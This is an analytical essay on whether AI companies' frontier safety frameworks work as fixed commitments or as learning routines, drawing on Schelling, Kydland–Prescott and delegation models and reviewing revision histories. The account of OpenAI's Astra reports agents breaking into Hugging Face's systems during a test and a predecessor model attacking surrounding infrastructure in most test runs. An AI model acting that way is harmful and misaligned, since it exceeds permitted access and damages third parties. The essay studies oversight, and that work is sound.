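# AI companies' frontier safety frameworks: internal learning routines or fixed public commitments?

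## What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company states how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The company names the dangers it will test for, the level of ability at which each becomes serious, and the protections it will have in place when a model reaches that level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies have other policies for everyday harms such as false or offensive output.

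### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), Anthropic was the first company to try it, with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) in May 2024.

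That same month, the UK and Republic of Korea governments (2024) announced in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Naver and Zhipu, had each promised to publish a safety framework. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The commitments were not legally binding. Four more companies joined later.

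Twelve companies had a framework at METR's last full count, in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also lists six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also says that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of the activity since then seems to have come from the same firms. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reported fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all companies that METR had already counted.

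### The parts of a framework

A framework usually starts with threat categories, the kinds of catastrophe the company will watch for. METR found that the three most common are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself, which could make progress too fast for anyone to supervise. OpenAI tracks these three, adding chemical weapons to the biological category. It includes a category only if the harm meets five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Companies differ on which other categories to include. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 because it did not meet the criteria, while Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a category for "harmful manipulation", which the company calls exploratory.

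Within each category, the company describes one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger. In biology, that means giving a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A model at the Critical level creates a danger with no ready precedent, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels and, since April 2026, a lower tier of Tracked Capability Levels for harm that would be significant but not severe.

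Most of these thresholds are described in words, though xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. OpenAI uses a number for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical level if it causes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

A company also has to decide when a model that has crossed a threshold is safe enough to release with its safeguards on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, treats this as a separate kind of threshold in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. The wording here is much looser. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google DeepMind requires the risk to be at an "acceptable level". These phrases hide much of the judgement in a framework, and an outsider cannot check them against a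 test score.

Evaluations measure how close a model is to a threshold. Their main weakness is that they can miss abilities that a determined user would later draw out. OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, equips it with the best supporting software available, and still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" intended to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. By METR's count, only seven of the twelve frameworks state an intention to bring out a model's full abilities in testing.

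Safeguards are the measures that lower the risk. Some protect a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because a thief who copies them can run the model and remove its restrictions. Others limit what users can do with the model or what the model can do on its own, for example by training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, or restricting access to trusted customers. METR found limits on use in all twelve frameworks and protection of weights in eleven. Nine companies state conditions for holding back a release, and eight state conditions for stopping development.

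At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on whether safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The chief executive can also act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer and assigns release decisions to "the appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute judged that the companies' frameworks have "weak teeth", partly because it is unclear who has the authority to decide.

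The last part, which all twelve companies include, covers changes to the document itself. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each promise a review at least once a year. At OpenAI, the advisory group makes recommendations on amendments and the leadership decides, as they do for releases. Neither company gives outsiders a formal say.

### One commitment, from test to decision

If-then commitments tie these parts together. They are promises of the form "if a model reaches this threshold, we will have these safeguards or stop". According to the Frontier Model Forum, such commitments let a company prepare for a danger that does not exist yet, without introducing safeguards too early or starting on them too late.

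OpenAI's cybersecurity category shows how such a promise works. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. The 2025 framework has five steps between a test result and a decision.

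1. OpenAI runs automated tests on the model. It has chosen beforehand the scores that indicate a possible crossing, and staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or that it has not, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack exercise by human experts.
3. If the model has crossed, staff write a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways in which severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains.
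4. The group recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes stronger ones.
5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.

The High and Critical levels differ mainly in when safeguards are required. A model at High needs adequate safeguards against misuse before release, along with security controls during development. A model at Critical also needs the misuse safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified a Critical standard of protection. The 2025 document illustrates the High standard over several pages but doesn't include a Critical one.

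OpenAI's framework also allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a fixed standard could put a careful company at a disadvantage while others press ahead, but a standard that changes with competitors' practices invites "risk creep", in which the accepted level of danger gradually rises.

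The Critical branch first became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It then began to monitor every use of Astra with software tools, including use inside the company. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in its latest models' reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The two-week pause is not a clear example of a threshold prompting action, because OpenAI attributed it to a recent incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

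On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) formally placed Astra at Critical. The model had built a working attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it had combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control. In safeguard tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. In another test, which tempted models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their task, GPT‑5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient and released the model on 3 September, initially limiting its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

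In outline, OpenAI followed the written procedure, completing it in just under four weeks. It is less clear whether it met the requirement to "halt", because it continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls and restarted the large run on 28 August, before announcing the Critical finding. It may have settled on a Critical standard internally by then, but the 2025 document contains nothing outsiders could compare that standard with. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it was still describing the update as a future step.

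### Frameworks and system cards

OpenAI left many details of the Astra tests to the model's system card. A system card is a report on one model that a company usually publishes at release, with test results and a description of the safeguards. It provides evidence of how the company applied its framework, which contains rules that apply across models, to that model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary for the Astra launch, belongs in the same category as the card. California's new disclosure law also distinguishes a company's framework from the transparency report it must provide on each model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, which notes that a system card with the right contents can serve as that report.

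Readers need both documents to check whether a company kept its commitments, and even then they may not be able to tell. OpenAI, for example, promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each category and its reasons for a release, but reserves the right to redact or summarise them to protect safety or intellectual property.

### Promise and living document

The companies write parts of their frameworks as commitments. OpenAI wrote in 2025, "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards", and it wanted the public, governments and other companies to be able to "trust in our adherence to this policy". Google DeepMind states that external releases "take place only after" a review has found the remaining risk acceptable.

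The frameworks also use provisional language. OpenAI called its framework "a living document" in both the first and second versions. Google DeepMind writes of its own, "we expect it to evolve substantially". METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's RSP. In METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks, every company provides for changing the document, but only nine say when they would hold back a model.

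Lawmakers increasingly treat the frameworks as a means of holding companies to account, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which examined what twelve of them "actually commit each company to do". When a company rewrites a threshold because it has learned something new about a threat, people who relied on the old wording can reasonably object, even though the company had good reason to change it. The question is whether a framework works better as a routine through which a company learns and changes its practice, or as a fixed public promise that outsiders can hold it to.

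## Commitment, learning and publication: three separate notions

The choice between a learning routine and a fixed public promise involves commitment, learning and publication, which are separate notions. A company can bind itself to a rule without publishing it, publish a rule it remains free to drop, or learn a great deal without changing its rule. Economists and organisation scholars have mostly studied the three notions separately.

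### Commitment

*An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the economist Thomas Schelling, described the tactic of commitment as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In one of its examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Announcing that he won't go higher achieves little, since the seller knows that he would. Suppose he instead makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet does best to accept $16,000.

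Unlike a statement of intention, the bet changes what the buyer will want to do when the time comes. A commitment is therefore an act that makes it impossible or damaging for someone to do later what they would otherwise prefer to do. OpenAI's promise to build safeguards before deploying its most capable models is a commitment only to the extent that breaking it would harm OpenAI.

If a company breaks its promises, the most likely harm is to its reputation. Schelling thought that pledging one's reputation was a powerful way to commit, and sometimes the only one available, but it works only if an audience can see both the promise and the outcome. Outsiders can read OpenAI's promises in full, but not necessarily the evidence that it kept them.

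Schelling also described how people escape from commitments. The seller in his example could find the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. A company that can amend its own framework can escape more easily, because it can release itself. Schelling also described casuistry, where someone who wants to give way reinterprets an earlier promise so that giving way appears consistent with it. Vague terms such as "acceptable level" make this easier.

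Schelling's buyer binds himself to beat an opponent, but Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) shows that a government may need to bind itself even when it wants only what is best for its citizens. In their example, nobody ought to build on a flood plain, but if people do, the government's best response is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this and build, so the government pays for protection that should not have been needed. A law against building would have left everyone better off. Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that policy would have had less reason to invent.

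The general argument needs only two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ what other people do in each period, and S the welfare of society. People choose x₁ partly according to what they expect π₂ to be. By the second period x₁ is in the past, so a government with full discretion picks the π₂ that satisfies

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

The best plan, seen from the start, has an extra term for the effect of the expected policy on earlier behaviour:

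∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The two conditions agree only if the later policy doesn't affect x₁ or x₁ doesn't affect welfare. Under discretion, policymakers end up with a worse result even though they choose the best option at every step. Kydland and Prescott stressed that the problem is not that policymakers are "stupid or evil".

For a frontier safety framework, π₂ is what the company does when a model crosses a threshold, and x₁ is what everyone else does before then. Rivals decide how hard to race, governments decide whether to legislate, and researchers decide where to work. By the time the model arrives, they have made those decisions, and releasing it may then look like the company's best choice. If outsiders expect this, they will ignore the promise from the start. Kydland and Prescott's reasoning gives the company a reason to make its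 framework a fixed commitment only if the framework changes what rivals, governments or employees expect, and so how they behave.

Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules, so that everyone could recognise a deviation. The rules did not have to be permanent, but they suggested making them slow to change except in emergencies. One of their ideas was that Congress should legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. Two years would be a long time in AI, but a shorter delay could apply the same principle.

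### Learning

Chris Argyris, who studied how managers reason, wrote in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (1982) that an organisation learns to the extent that it identifies and corrects errors. He and Donald Schön divided such learning into two kinds, single-loop and double-loop. A thermostat that turns the heat on when the room falls below 68 degrees illustrates single-loop learning, because it corrects an error without checking whether the setting is right. Double-loop learning would also involve checking whether 68 was the right temperature. Argyris and Schön wrote in 1978 that double-loop learning modifies "an organization's underlying norms, policies and objectives" (quoted in *Chris Argyris*, a profile on the education website infed).

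Both single-loop and double-loop learning can occur under a framework. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group finds a model's safeguards insufficient and proposes stronger ones, it corrects an action without changing the standard. In 2025, OpenAI changed the standard by dropping persuasion from its list of dangers. This was double-loop learning if OpenAI made the change because of something it had learned. Readers can't tell from the new text whether it did, because a company that dropped a category for convenience would make the same edit.

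The thermostat also shows that fixed rules and learning can be compatible. Single-loop learning needs a fixed aim, since a thermostat with no setting has no errors to correct. A company can hold a threshold constant for years while getting better at testing for it and guarding against it. Only double-loop learning conflicts with a fixed threshold, and even then the company could bind itself to a procedure for changing it, such as a period of notice.

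Argyris was pessimistic about how often organisations manage double-loop learning. He thought that control systems, quality checks and audits serve single-loop learning, and that people find errors much harder to bring up when the objectives are in doubt or somebody might get into trouble. He described the top managers of a large newspaper, who competed with one another and believed that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would cure the problem. He doubted it but helped them to get technical advice. A year after the changes, some errors had gone, but the harder ones were hidden inside the new financial system. By analogy, a safety team could become very good at running its tests without ever asking whether they measure the danger. The evidence for the general claim is narrow, however, because, as the infed profile points out, Argyris and his associates did most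 of the research on the patterns of reasoning that he blamed for the problem.

Argyris and Schön also distinguished an espoused theory, which people say they act on, from a theory-in-use, which actually governs what they do. A published framework is an espoused theory. Nine versions of Anthropic's policy record what the company says it does, and its practice may have changed either more or less than the text did.

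An organisation has to build what it learns into its procedures if the lessons are to outlast the people who learned them. In *Organizational Learning*, a review of the field, Levitt and March (1988) described organisations as learning by "encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior". They count rules, procedures, strategies and technologies as routines, which can survive a large turnover of staff. A learning routine is, more narrowly, a repeated internal procedure that compares what the company expected with what happened and changes practice accordingly. A company has one if it predicts a model's test scores, checks the prediction and then revises its test schedule, but not if it rewrites its framework every year without looking back at the previous year's predictions.

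The purest case of learning from experience in Levitt and March's review comes from aircraft factories. Researchers in the 1930s and 1940s found that the labour cost of an airframe fell by about the same proportion each time cumulative output doubled. If the first airframe cost C₁ in labour, the nth cost about C₁n⁻ᵃ, where a is a constant. A factory gets quick, numerical feedback many times over, whereas an AI company releases a few models a year and hopes never to see the catastrophe its safeguards are meant to prevent.

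This exposes it to what Levitt and March called superstitious learning, in which people feel that they are learning but misjudge which actions produced the result. An organisation that always succeeds credits its success to whatever routines it followed. If no catastrophe occurs, every safeguard seems to have worked, even those that had no effect. A learning routine for severe risks therefore has to use other evidence, such as wrong forecasts, safeguards that hired attackers broke, and incidents that stopped short of disaster.

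Levitt and March also gave a reason, unrelated to promises, to keep some targets fixed. Organisations judge success by comparing results with targets, but they also change the targets. A target that adapts very quickly will always be close to current performance, so whether the organisation ends up above or below it is almost a matter of chance. If a company moved its thresholds each time a new model approached them, it would learn very little from the fact that no model had crossed one.

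### Can the text change, and can outsiders see it?

Whether a framework's text can change and whether outsiders can see it are separate questions. People who call a framework a "living document" are talking about the first, while people who call it a public commitment are talking about both. Schelling mentioned trucks with signs saying that the driver could not control the alarm and lock system. The lock takes away the driver's choice and robbers learn this from the sign, but a truck could have either one without the other.

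| | Outsiders can see the rule | Outsiders cannot see the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to change** | A law that takes effect only after two years | A binding offer in a letter that has not arrived |
| **Easy to change** | A public framework with a log of changes | A testing team's working practice |

Outsiders can rely most on a rule that is public and hard to change, because they can plan around it and recognise a breach. Mistakes in such a rule are also the most damaging. Schelling warned that parties who bind themselves risk ending up in positions from which neither can move, and a company that had fixed a bad threshold would have to either follow a rule it knew was wrong or break its word. None of the three largest frameworks fits this category fully, because the companies can amend them.

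A public text with a change log loses some of that reliability. Outsiders can still compare the new wording with the old and ask why the company changed it, so the company risks its reputation when it weakens a rule as well as when it breaks one. OpenAI accepted a similar risk in the clause that lets it lower its requirements after a competitor's release, because it must announce the change. The log does little for someone who has already relied on the old wording. If it appears on the same day as the new rule, a government that held off legislating because of the old rule finds out too late. Advance notice would help more than a fuller explanation afterwards.

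A rule that is hard to change can be useful inside a company even if it is secret. A board can give its chief executive an instruction that she can't alter, and a testing team can set the passing score before anyone sees the results, as OpenAI does, so that nobody changes it afterwards. If the purpose is to influence outsiders, though, Schelling was right to call commitment a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see it. He imagined two parties who bargain by letter and whose offers bind them as soon as they sign. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then both are bound to incompatible positions and there is no sale. An unpublished rule also can't reassure anyone outside the company, and that includes any Critical standard that OpenAI may have settled on internally.

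Most of a company's everyday safety work is private and easy to change. Argyris's account of information inside firms explains why people value this. Information that stays close to the work is concrete, covers the process as well as the result, and lets people correct errors before they become serious. But other people can't compare or check it, so top managers ask for abstract performance figures, which leave out how the result came about. A published framework is even further from the work. The people running the tests probably do much of their learning in forms that would make little sense on a company's website. They could also lower a standard in this private work without anyone noticing.

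Parts of a single framework can fall into several of these categories. OpenAI's definition of High ability is public and open to amendment, its indicator scores stay fixed at least for the length of a test, and its engineers can presumably adjust their methods from week to week. Asking which parts a company should keep fixed, and how firmly, makes more sense than asking whether the whole document should be fixed.

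### A model of how much to fix

Bengt Holmström introduced economists' standard model for this kind of problem in 1977. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) summarises it as a principal leaving a decision to an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. More discretion lets the principal benefit from the agent's knowledge, but it also lets the agent move the decision towards its own preference. The principal cannot pay or fine the agent, and chooses only which decisions to allow.

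Suppose the public is the principal, an AI company is the agent, and safeguards differ only in strictness. The right strictness for a particular model is θ, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The public knows only this range. The company knows θ exactly but would prefer θ − b, where b is its bias toward laxity. The company adopts some strictness y, and the public's loss is the squared distance (y − θ)², so being too strict is as bad as being too lax by the same amount. Strictness can go below 0, so the company can always choose θ − b unless a rule forbids it.

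If the company has full discretion, it chooses y = θ − b. This is always b below the right strictness, so the public loses b².

If the public fixes the strictness at some number c, the company's bias no longer matters, but neither does its knowledge. The expected loss is

∫₀¹ (c − θ)² dθ = 1/12 + (c − 1/2)²,

which is smallest at c = 1/2, where it equals 1/12, or about 0.083. Discretion therefore beats the best fixed rule as long as b² is less than 1/12, that is, while b is below about 0.29.

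The public could also set a minimum standard m and leave the company free above it. The company then stays at the minimum whenever θ − b is less than m, which happens when θ is less than m + b, and otherwise chooses θ − b as before. Adding the losses from the two ranges gives

L(m) = ∫₀ᵐ⁺ᵇ (m − θ)² dθ + (1 − m − b)b² = (m³ + b³)/3 + (1 − m − b)b².

The derivative with respect to m is m² − b², so the best minimum is m = b. Substituting this into the formula gives a loss of b² − 4b³/3 for b up to 1/2.

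| Bias b | Full discretion | Fixed rule at 1/2 | Minimum standard at b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

A few cases at b = 0.2 show where the gain comes from. If the right strictness is 0.7, the company chooses 0.5, and the minimum of 0.2 makes no difference. If the right strictness is 0.3, the company would like 0.1 but has to adopt 0.2, which halves its error. If the right strictness is 0.1, the minimum makes the company too strict by 0.1, whereas without it the company would have been too lax by 0.2. The minimum binds whenever the right strictness θ is below 0.4, and the average right strictness across those cases is 0.2, equal to the minimum.

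For every bias b between 0 and 1/2, the minimum standard does better than either full discretion or the fixed rule. It helps most around b = 0.29, where the other two do equally well and the minimum standard cuts the loss by more than a third. It barely improves on full discretion when the bias is small. Once the bias reaches 1/2, the public gains nothing from the company's knowledge, so the fixed rule does just as well.

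Melumad and Shibano showed in 1991 that this kind of limit is the best of all rules that don't involve chance. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues then proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009) that adding chance doesn't improve on it. In both papers the agent prefers a higher number, the reverse of the case here, and the best limit is a ceiling at 1 − b.

The result depends on strictness being continuous, whereas real frameworks tend to have a few levels. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) solves the model for a small number of possible values of θ. In that version, the principal does better by also ruling out some of the intermediate choices. With well-spaced safeguard levels, the company would choose something stricter than it wanted in every case, including the most dangerous ones, because even it would find the next level down too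 lax.

All of this assumes that the company can't go below the minimum. If it can, it will choose θ − b again and the loss will return to b², so something like Schelling's bet must hold the minimum in place. A minimum requires less publication, because outsiders can check it by seeing only the safeguards that the company adopted. To judge how well the company used its freedom above the minimum, they would need to know θ, which means seeing the evidence about the AI model itself.

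### What the model leaves out

Nobody knows b, the company's bias toward laxity. It depends on the company's finances, rivals and staff, and the company itself may misjudge it. The formula for L(m) gives the loss from setting the minimum on a mistaken estimate. If the public believes the bias is 0.2 and sets the minimum there, but the true bias is 0.4, the loss is 0.088. That is slightly more than under the fixed rule but far less than the 0.160 under full discretion. If the public instead sets a minimum of 0.4 for a company whose bias is 0.2, the loss is 0.040, the same as under full discretion. For biases up to 1/3, any minimum between 0 and 2b gives a smaller loss than full discretion. A low minimum is therefore fairly safe even when the public has only a rough idea of the bias.

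The public might instead try to make companies reveal their bias by offering them a choice of rules. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, found that this is worthwhile only if the principal isn't too averse to large errors. The menu then has one option that allows only moderate decisions and another that allows only extreme ones, and the less biased agents choose the second. A principal who is averse enough to large errors should set the same limit for everyone. Large errors seem to matter most in problems like catastrophic risk, which favours a common minimum. However, Laussel and Long (2019) studied how much voters should restrict a politician when they know neither the facts nor the politician's preferences. They found that voters should allow a wider range of choices when the facts are more uncertain. The dangers of frontier models are very uncertain, which favours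 more discretion.

The model also assumes that the company already knows θ. In reality, the company has to run expensive tests to find out, and how hard it looks will depend on what it can do with the answer. Ball and Gao built this into the model by letting the agent choose how much effort to spend on finding out. The agent stops when the expected gain from a little more effort no longer outweighs the effort. Under the fixed rule, a company gains nothing from knowing θ, because it must do the same thing whatever it finds.

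Applying the same squared-distance measure to the company's own preferences gives the size of that incentive under the other two rules. Under full discretion, learning θ reduces the company's expected loss by 1/12, or 0.083. With the best minimum, the reduction is 0.062 for a bias of 0.2 but only 0.003 for a bias of 0.4, because the minimum then binds in four cases out of five. So a rule that works well when a strongly biased company already knows the danger also removes nearly all of the company's reason to learn it. Not learning θ would hurt the public too. Under full discretion, a company with a bias of 0.2 that never learned θ would choose 0.3, and the expected public loss would be 0.123, higher than under the fixed rule.

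When the bias is small, Ball and Gao's remedy is to forbid the decisions closest to the one the agent would make without information. Guessing then becomes less attractive, so the agent has more reason to gather information. A rough equivalent for AI companies would be a rule against carrying over the last model's safeguards by default. Ball and Gao also found that, when the effort of gathering information falls within a certain range, the principal prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. The principal and the biased agent would make different choices without information, so the principal loses less by ruling out the agent's choice.

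The model does not include publication, though publication might change both the bias and the knowledge. It could reduce b if customers and employees punish a company that they can see is lax. It could increase b if a company that reports its dangers frankly loses business to rivals that keep quiet, and so faces more pressure to save on safeguards. The effect on knowledge may be harder to observe. Anesi and Seidmann give the example of a defence lawyer who must tell the court if her client intends to lie, and can avoid having to do so by not asking overly detailed questions. A company that has publicly promised expensive safeguards above a certain threshold has a similar reason not to look too closely at how near its model is to that threshold.

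## What the revision histories show

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published fifteen versions of their frameworks since September 2023. A revision can loosen a framework by requiring less of the company, tighten it by requiring more, or clarify it by stating the same requirements more precisely. Many of the twelve revisions do more than one of these, so the last column of the table gives only a rough direction for each.

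| Version | Date | Time since last version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | – | – |
| RSP 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 days | Fewer fixed test methods, longer gap between evaluations; new threshold for AI research, new internal reports | Mostly loosening, some tightening |
| RSP 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 days | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Both |
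| RSP 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 days | More insiders left out of the ASL-3 security standard | Loosening |
| RSP 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 days | No more unilateral promise to stop; new Risk Reports and Roadmap | Loosening of the main promise, tightening of reporting |
| RSP 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 days | More exact threshold for AI research | Clarifying |
| RSP 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 days | New powers over external review for Anthropic's oversight trust | Tightening |
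| RSP 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 days | New wording of the threshold for novel weapons | Both |
| RSP 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 days | Narrower threshold for AI research; fewer staff see full Risk Reports | Mostly loosening |
| Preparedness Framework (Beta) | December 2023 | – | – | – |
| Preparedness Framework 2 | 15 April 2025 | About 16 months | No persuasion category, new clause on rivals; new safeguards against misaligned models | Both |
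| FSF 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | – | – | – |
| FSF 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 263 days | Covers models that deceive their developers | Tightening |
| FSF 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 230 days | New category for harmful manipulation; more exact critical levels | Tightening and clarifying |
| FSF 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 207 days | Tracked Capability Levels; stronger security | Tightening |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which includes a change log going back to 2023, seems to be the latest RSP. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of its framework by early December 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way and that most of the existing text dated from 2023. OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version when it placed Astra at Critical two weeks later. OpenAI's *Frontier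 Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, is a separate document about legal requirements.

The companies revise at very different speeds. Google DeepMind has published a new version every seven to nine months. Anthropic took thirteen months to make its first revision, but the four since version 3.0 came about a month apart. OpenAI's second version has been in place for almost twenty months. OpenAI promises only to "review and potentially update" the framework each year, so it may have kept that promise without changing the text, and outsiders can't tell whether it has.

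### How to tell learning from retreat

Four questions help to tell whether a company revised a rule because it had learned something or because it wanted to escape the rule:

1. Did the company cite evidence, such as a test result, a wrong forecast or a safeguard that failed?
2. Did it make the change before the rule began to bind?
3. Do its changes go both ways?
4. Did it keep the old text and publish a marked comparison with the new one?

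Evidence matters because an argument that was already available when the company wrote a rule doesn't explain why it later changed its mind. Timing matters because, as Kydland and Prescott argued, the temptation to depart from a plan comes when it is time to follow it. Well before then, a company doesn't know what it will have to give up to follow a rule and has less reason to bend the wording. But people also learn most about a rule when they first try to apply it, so an honest correction may come late.

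The direction of changes is informative if a company's first drafts were as likely to be too strict as too lax. Five corrections would then all go the same way only once in 16 times (2 × (1/2)⁵). But a company that deliberately started with strict placeholders would have honest reasons to loosen more often than it tightened. Tightening is also weak evidence if the company gives up nothing by doing it.

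A marked comparison lets outsiders check what a company changed, though not why. On its page of RSP updates, Anthropic (2026) provides one for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, so readers get the most help with some of the smallest changes. A marked copy of a complete rewrite might be unreadable, but readers could follow a list matching each old commitment to its replacement. Google DeepMind lists all four versions of its framework without a comparison, and OpenAI's second version has an appendix describing twelve changes.

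### The lapses before RSP 2.0

When Anthropic replaced its first RSP after thirteen months, it admitted to four lapses. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit. Staff had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without amending the policy that named them. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best. The policy also required tests to show that a model was a sixfold increase in scale away from danger, but the tests in one domain were not designed to show this. Anthropic judged that all four lapses had posed minimal risk.

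It changed its practice in response to only one of these, the weak elicitation, by starting to track such gaps systematically. For the other three it changed the rule, extending the interval to six months, no longer naming the evaluations in advance, and replacing the sixfold buffer with "informal estimates" of how further scaling would affect a model's abilities.

A delay of three days is about 3% of three months, which is a weak reason to double the interval. Anthropic gave a better reason in the change log, where it wrote that the three-month schedule had made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. A company can learn this kind of thing only by trying to follow its own rule, though Anthropic gave no figures for how much the extra time improved the results. The case for dropping the buffer is similar. Anthropic had tried to measure the buffer and concluded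 that the science was not mature enough, but it could also have responded to that uncertainty by requiring a larger margin.

Anthropic also treated its old threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, as a placeholder. A model that reached the threshold needed stronger safeguards under version 1.0, but only further testing and faster preparation under version 2.0. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats, and that it no longer thought these abilities called for ASL-3. If so, the original rule was deliberately cautious, and some loosening was to be expected.

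About half of the eleven changes Anthropic listed required less of the company or left more to its discretion. Three clearly required more: a new threshold for models that can speed up AI research, new reports on capabilities and safeguards, and a larger role for internal critics and outside experts. Anthropic also retained its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But most of what it added was procedure, and the parts it loosened included several numbers that an outsider could in principle have checked, such as the three-month interval, the sixfold buffer and a requirement to use 1% of a model's computing budget on elicitation.

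On the whole, RSP 2.0 looks more like learning than retreat. Anthropic described its failures in detail and made the changes seven months before it first activated ASL-3. The disclosure would have been more convincing if Anthropic had reported each lapse when it happened. Instead, the company removed several rules and disclosed on the same day that it had broken them.

### Two changes just before ASL-3

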